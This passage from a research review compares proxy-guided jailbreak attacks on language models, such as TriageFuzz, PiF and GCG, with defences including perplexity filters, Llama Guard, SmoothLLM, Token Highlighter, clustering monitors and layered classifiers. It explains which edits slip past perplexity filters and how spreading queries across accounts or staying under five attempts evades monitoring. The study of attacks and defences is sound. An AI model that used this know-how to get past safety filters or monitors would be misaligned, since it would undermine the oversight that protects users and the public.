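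On the cyberbullying test, edits to the words that SHAP ranked highest changed only about 3% of RoBERTa's own answers, but keyboard slips in the same words changed 35% of Mistral's and 45% of Bielik's. If the ranking had worked by identifying words that RoBERTa and the target models both depend on, RoBERTa's answers should have changed more often too. Part of the difference may come from the dataset's uneven labels, since a classifier that strongly favours one label will rarely switch.

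The researchers also did not compare RoBERTa's ranking with the targets' own rankings, though they acknowledge that these could differ and might be more precise. A check on a few hundred texts would have been feasible, since all three targets are open-weight models and deleting words one at a time would have avoided the memory needed to compute gradients.

Misspelling words is also quite different from what TriageFuzz and PiF do. The most similar edit, replacing a word with a related one, usually did less damage than misspelling. On Mistral, it changed 1.6% to 10.3% of correct answers, depending on the test set. The Polish study suggests typing errors might also help a harmful request get past a model's safety training, but it didn't test any such requests.

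### When gradients barely beat chance

A ranking can fail to beat random choice even when it comes from the target itself. GCG, which adds a string of tokens to a request, uses gradients to decide which tokens to try in each position. In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) tested how well gradients rank these tokens, using 20 harmful requests and four random positions in the added string for each. At each position, they tried every token in the model's vocabulary (32,000 to about 128,000 tokens, depending on the model) and ranked the tokens by how much closer they brought the model to the desired reply. They compared this true ranking with the gradient's ranking.

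Their measure was rank-biased overlap, which compares the top token of two lists, then the top two, and so on, and averages the share of tokens the lists have in common. On four models the gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517, while random order scored about 0.50. For similar attacks on image models, the score usually exceeds 0.90. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the change. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and an attacker can change a pixel very slightly, but replacing a token is a large change.

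The overlap score probably understates how useful the gradient is. Rank-biased overlap normally gives more weight to the top of the list, which would put the score for two random rankings of 32,000 tokens close to zero. A random score of 0.50 is what you would expect if every depth counted almost equally. With equal weights, a ranking that put the best 100 tokens in perfect order and shuffled the rest would score only about 0.517. An attack tries only tokens near the top, so it could benefit from a ranking that this measure barely distinguishes from chance.

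The difference is larger in the attacks themselves. After 500 rounds, GCG succeeded on 53.5% of requests to Llama 2 and 44.5% to Llama 3, while the same kind of search with random tokens succeeded on 28.0% and 33.5%. But a GCG round takes 85% longer, so 500 of them take about as long as 900 random ones. After 1,000 random rounds, the success rates were 37.5% and 47.0%. For roughly equal computing time, using the gradient therefore gave a much higher success rate on Llama 2 and a slightly lower one on Llama 3.

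Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, found less benefit on Llama 2. With the same number of model evaluations and an added string of the same length, random search had a success rate of 42% ± 4 points and GCG had 45% ± 5 points. Choosing better among the strings already found made far more difference. The success rate rose to about 80% when the researchers kept a varied set of candidates and checked the model's full replies to them.

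These experiments show why an attack needs a random control, since a ranking with a sound mathematical basis may add very little over random choice. They don't show that a proxy's word scores are useless, because they differ from the use of a proxy in three ways. They rank possible replacements for a token, whereas TriageFuzz and PiF rank the words already in the request. The tokens being replaced belong to an added string that needn't make sense. The gradients come from the target itself, so nothing has to transfer between models.

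### Feedback from the target

An attacker can also try to get more information from the target by prompting it to rate its confidence in its answers, as Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) did in *Confidence Elicitation*. They attacked Llama 3 and Mistral models on three classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the topics of news articles, and yes-or-no questions that require reasoning. They prompted the model for several guesses, then for a confidence rating for each on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". They combined the ratings into an estimated probability and used it to guide the search.

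The attack picks up to five words at random instead of ranking them, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a synonym if the model's stated confidence falls. In all six tests, it beat three other attacks that see only the model's answers, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Its success rates ranged from 18% to 46%, and successful attacks took an average of 11 to 43 queries, compared with 20 to 159 for the most similar rival. Good feedback on each change can therefore partly make up for a random choice of words.

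Asking the target for its confidence may not work as well for jailbreaks. Formento and colleagues suggest using stated confidence in attacks such as PAIR and TAP but didn't test it. A classifier's confidence in the right label is easy to interpret, but a chat model's confidence in its refusal may be a poor guide to how close it is to answering. A model that refuses a request may also refuse to discuss it. The query counts could also be too low, because each check takes two prompts, one for the guesses and one for the confidence ratings.

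When a service returns some log probabilities, an attacker can measure progress more directly. *Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that the probabilities for the first token of a reply follow a very consistent pattern in refusals. Its attack favours prompts that move the target away from this pattern. The attack succeeded on over 90% of requests to every open-weight model tested and over 94% of those to GPT-4.1. These rates don't measure how much the feedback helped, because the attack also selects from existing jailbreak templates.

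The target's first-token probability is more an alternative to the refusal score than to the token scores. An attacker has to send each finished prompt to the target anyway, so this probability requires no extra queries, and it comes from the target itself. However, it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to rank words by deletion. A proxy is therefore most useful for choosing words, and for judging whole prompts when the service returns only text, though that text can still provide some feedback. TriageFuzz shows the target's last reply to the rewriting model, and *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) has a judge grade each reply in several ways to guide the next attempt.

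The same question arises for prompt filters, which screen a request before it reaches the chat model. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that an open classifier's word ranking helped attacks on a closed filter for most of the methods tested, but each gain on jailbreaks was only one to three prompts out of 78.

How an attack compares with simpler methods also depends on the number of queries. *Fair ASR* (2026) re-tested 11 black-box attacks with equal limits on queries to the target. Their ranking changed with the limit, and simple techniques remained competitive. Some attacks also saved queries to the target by making more queries to the attacker's own models, and TriageFuzz does something similar.

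## How well do defences work against attacks guided by a proxy?

A service can supplement a model's safety training by checking or altering each prompt before the model answers it. Chen and colleagues tested TriageFuzz against three such defences. Lin and colleagues tested PiF against the same three types and a fourth, paraphrasing. In both studies, a safety classifier reduced the attack's success the most.

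### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks text that is very different from what a language model would predict. The perplexity of a text with n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 50, the prompt's perplexity is 50. Lin and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2 Large and blocked prompts that scored above 400.

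These filters are well suited to detecting attacks such as GCG, which adds a string of gibberish. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50. Adding 20 tokens with a probability of 1 in 50,000 each would raise it to about 1,600. Instead replacing three of the original tokens with ones ten times less likely would raise it only to 71. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a few unusual words that still fit the sentence have little effect.

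TriageFuzz makes fluent edits of this kind, and the filter cost it at most 3.5 percentage points on any target. (The paper's text puts the loss at under 3 points, but its own results include several of 3.5.)

PiF did worse, falling from 100% to 69.4% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Its replacements often damage the grammar, and its prompts can be so short that each odd word raises the perplexity considerably. In a ten-token request with a perplexity of 50, making five tokens a hundred times less likely would raise the perplexity to 500.

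### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier such as Llama Guard responds to a prompt's meaning, so a fluent prompt has no special advantage. This table shows TriageFuzz's success rates with 25 queries against each defence, including SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in the prompt.

| Target | No defence | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 96.0% | 95.5% | 66.0% | 81.0% |
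| Gemma 2 9B | 93.5% | 90.0% | 60.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 88.0% | 51.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.0% | 84.5% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.5% | 93.0% | 52.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.0% | 92.0% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Average | 92.2% | 90.5% | 57.8% | 73.3% |

Llama Guard lowered the success rate by 28.5 to 42 points, but the attack still worked on more than half of the requests.

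A persistent attacker could probably succeed more often than these results suggest. On the larger Qwen model, the success rate with Llama Guard was about 55% of the undefended rate at every budget from 10 to 25 queries, and the ratio was almost as stable on the other targets. If the attack had kept searching after each block, the ratio should have risen with the budget. Its stability suggests that Chen and colleagues ran the filter on prompts that had already succeeded without it, and counted each blocked prompt as a failure.

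A filter could be much more effective if the first block ends the attack. Suppose each query has a 10% chance of success and the filter blocks a third of the prompts that would have worked. With 25 queries per request, the attack would succeed on 93% of requests without the filter. With the filter, it would succeed on 82% if the attacker kept trying after a block, and 62% if the first block ended the attack.

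PiF's success rate fell much further, from 100% to 11.2%, when Lin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as a defence. This is expected from PiF's design, because a classifier can recognise the harmful words that PiF leaves in place. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different targets and judges. Lin and colleagues also tested versions of PiF adapted to the defences, and these regained some success.

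The same classifier lowered PAIR's success rate by only about five points, from 56.2% to 51.1%. Many of PAIR's "successes" were probably harmless exchanges that a classifier should allow, since the replies had an average harmfulness of only 1.52 out of 5. The small drop therefore may not mean that PAIR is good at hiding harmful requests.

A service can also run a classifier on the model's replies. Filtering them with MD-Judge, the judge in the TriageFuzz tests, would cut the measured success rate to zero. It would also block any harmless replies that MD-Judge misclassifies, and attackers could start looking for harmful replies that it misses. Still, an attack that disguises only the prompt has no direct way to disguise the reply.

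### Random changes and paraphrasing

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and combines the model's results for all of them. Chen and colleagues used ten copies and changed 20% of the characters. At that rate, a five-letter word has a 33% chance of surviving intact in each copy. These changes can ruin an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens, but a chat model can often still understand a misspelled sentence.

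SmoothLLM lowered TriageFuzz's average success rate across four query budgets from 87.9% to 62.4% on the larger Qwen model and from 85.6% to 73.3% on Gemma 7B. Chen and colleagues state that TriageFuzz succeeded more often against models defended by SmoothLLM than the other attacks did against undefended models. At 25 queries, this is true of the Gemma and Llama targets but not of the two Qwen models, where TAP without a defence had a success rate 8 and 9 points higher than TriageFuzz with SmoothLLM.

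TriageFuzz still beat the other black-box attacks when SmoothLLM was combined with either of the two filters, but the paper gives these success rates only in a chart. If Llama Guard and SmoothLLM acted independently, about 46% of requests would still succeed with 25 queries.

Paraphrasing defends a model by having another model reword each prompt before the target model receives it. Like SmoothLLM, it breaks up exact token sequences but is meant to keep the meaning. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to paraphrase the prompts, PiF still succeeded on 81.6% of requests, compared with 95.6% against SmoothLLM.

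These two figures for PiF again come from phrase matching, which counts a reply as a successful jailbreak even if the defence garbled the request and the model only asked what the user meant. A paraphrase can also turn an already damaged request into a harmless question.

### Token importance as a defence

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, used token importance to protect a model. A defender has the model's weights, so they can compute the scores on the protected model itself and don't need a proxy. The method has four steps:

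1. It computes how likely the model is to begin its reply with a fixed sentence agreeing to help. The negative logarithm of this probability is the "affirmation loss".
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for each token's embedding and uses the size of the gradient as the token's score.
3. It selects the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens and shrinks their embeddings, multiplying them by 0.3 for Vicuna or 0.5 for Llama 2.
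4. The model answers the altered prompt.

For example, if "bland" had the embedding (2, −1), multiplying it by 0.3 would give (0.6, −0.3). The word would still be there but would have less influence on the reply.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and TAP. On a Vicuna model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the average success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for the best alternative defence that kept the model similarly useful. Shrinking randomly chosen tokens worked less well, so the importance scores contributed to the result. On Llama 2, every defence they tested brought the success rate close to zero, so there was little difference between them.

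The defence adds only one forward and one backward run per prompt, compared with ten full runs for the SmoothLLM setting above. Its main drawback is that it lowers the quality of ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues measured this when they combined Token Highlighter with an instruction reminding Vicuna to behave responsibly. They used the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred Vicuna's answers to those of an older model.

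| Embeddings multiplied by | Attack success | Win rate on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reminder only) | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

Attacks adapted to Token Highlighter raised the success rate by at most 10 points.

Hu and colleagues did not test TriageFuzz or PiF, and their results may not apply to them. All the highlighted tokens in their GCG examples were in the added string, and many in the TAP examples belonged to the story or role-play around the request. TriageFuzz mainly rewrites the request itself, so there may be less added text to weaken. The size of a gradient doesn't show its direction, so their method could also shrink a word that was helping the model to refuse.

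### Limits on queries

A limit on failed prompts restricts the number of queries an attacker can make, which a proxy is meant to reduce, but TriageFuzz can work with fairly few. With 10 queries, it succeeded on an average of 63.8% of requests to the six open-weight models, about the same as PAIR and TAP with 25. A limit strict enough to stop TriageFuzz would also affect users whose harmless requests the model refuses by mistake. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts.

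### Detecting similar prompts

A service can look for groups of similar prompts across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), which describes one such design, found that ordinary monitors did poorly when attackers divided their activity among many accounts. It also reports that its design adds little delay to most requests.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a clustering-based defence against attacks that refine a prompt over many attempts. The defence turns each prompt into a vector and adds it to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. When a group reaches five prompts, a language model judges whether a sample of them looks like an attack. If so, the defence blocks every later prompt that falls into the group.

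An attack counted as successful in these tests if the defence let the harmful prompt through, whatever a chat model might have replied. The defence reduced PAIR's success rate from 80% to 9%, even with 9,600 queries per request. It also stopped every attempt by Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which learns only from whether the classifier blocks each prompt and had a 77% success rate against a classifier that judged each prompt separately.

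The defence gave more protection than the classifier alone, but it blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, ten times as many. Attackers who adapted to it regained success rates of up to 100%.

This kind of detection makes a proxy more valuable to an attacker, who can use it to rank tokens without sending the target any prompts. To rank the tokens of a 30-token request by deletion on the target, the attacker would have to send 31 nearly identical prompts, and the defence would examine the group after the fifth.

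The rewritten prompts could still reveal the attack, because TriageFuzz sends variations of a single request. But some attacks would succeed before the group reached five queries. If every query had the same chance of success, TriageFuzz's results with 10 queries would imply a success rate with five of about 40% on the open-weight models and 30% on GPT-4o. PiF also averaged fewer than five queries on Llama 2, though it needed far more on commercial models.

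### Layered classifiers on commercial models

The classifiers that now protect some commercial models are much stronger than the defences in the TriageFuzz and PiF papers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on the model's activations checks every exchange as the model writes its reply. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

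The probe resembles TriageFuzz's refusal score, but it uses all the model's layers and keeps scoring during the reply. A rewrite that lowers a proxy's score for the prompt therefore might not be enough to get a harmful answer past the probe.

Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges. With substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version. These jailbreaks work across most harmful questions in a subject.

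These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are unlikely to stop many of the HarmBench requests used to test TriageFuzz, such as requests for harassment or misinformation. They are also vulnerable to attackers who can send enough queries. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of harmful biology queries past Anthropic's deployed classifier. Sabolić and colleagues allowed the same attack 250,000 queries per request, so a service has reason to look for similar prompts as well as judge each prompt individually.

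Protection also varies widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four commercial models. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost at more than $14,000. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the costs for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $58 and $278.

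FAR.AI's test used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, and contrasts it with attacks that adjust the prompt after each refusal, as TriageFuzz does. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute says the institute's team broke every leading model it tested, but newer safeguards took far more work to break.

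Apparently no one has published a test of TriageFuzz or PiF against these layered systems. The closest recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be 30% for Astra and 77% for Neon, but the real chances would probably be lower because some requests are harder than others.
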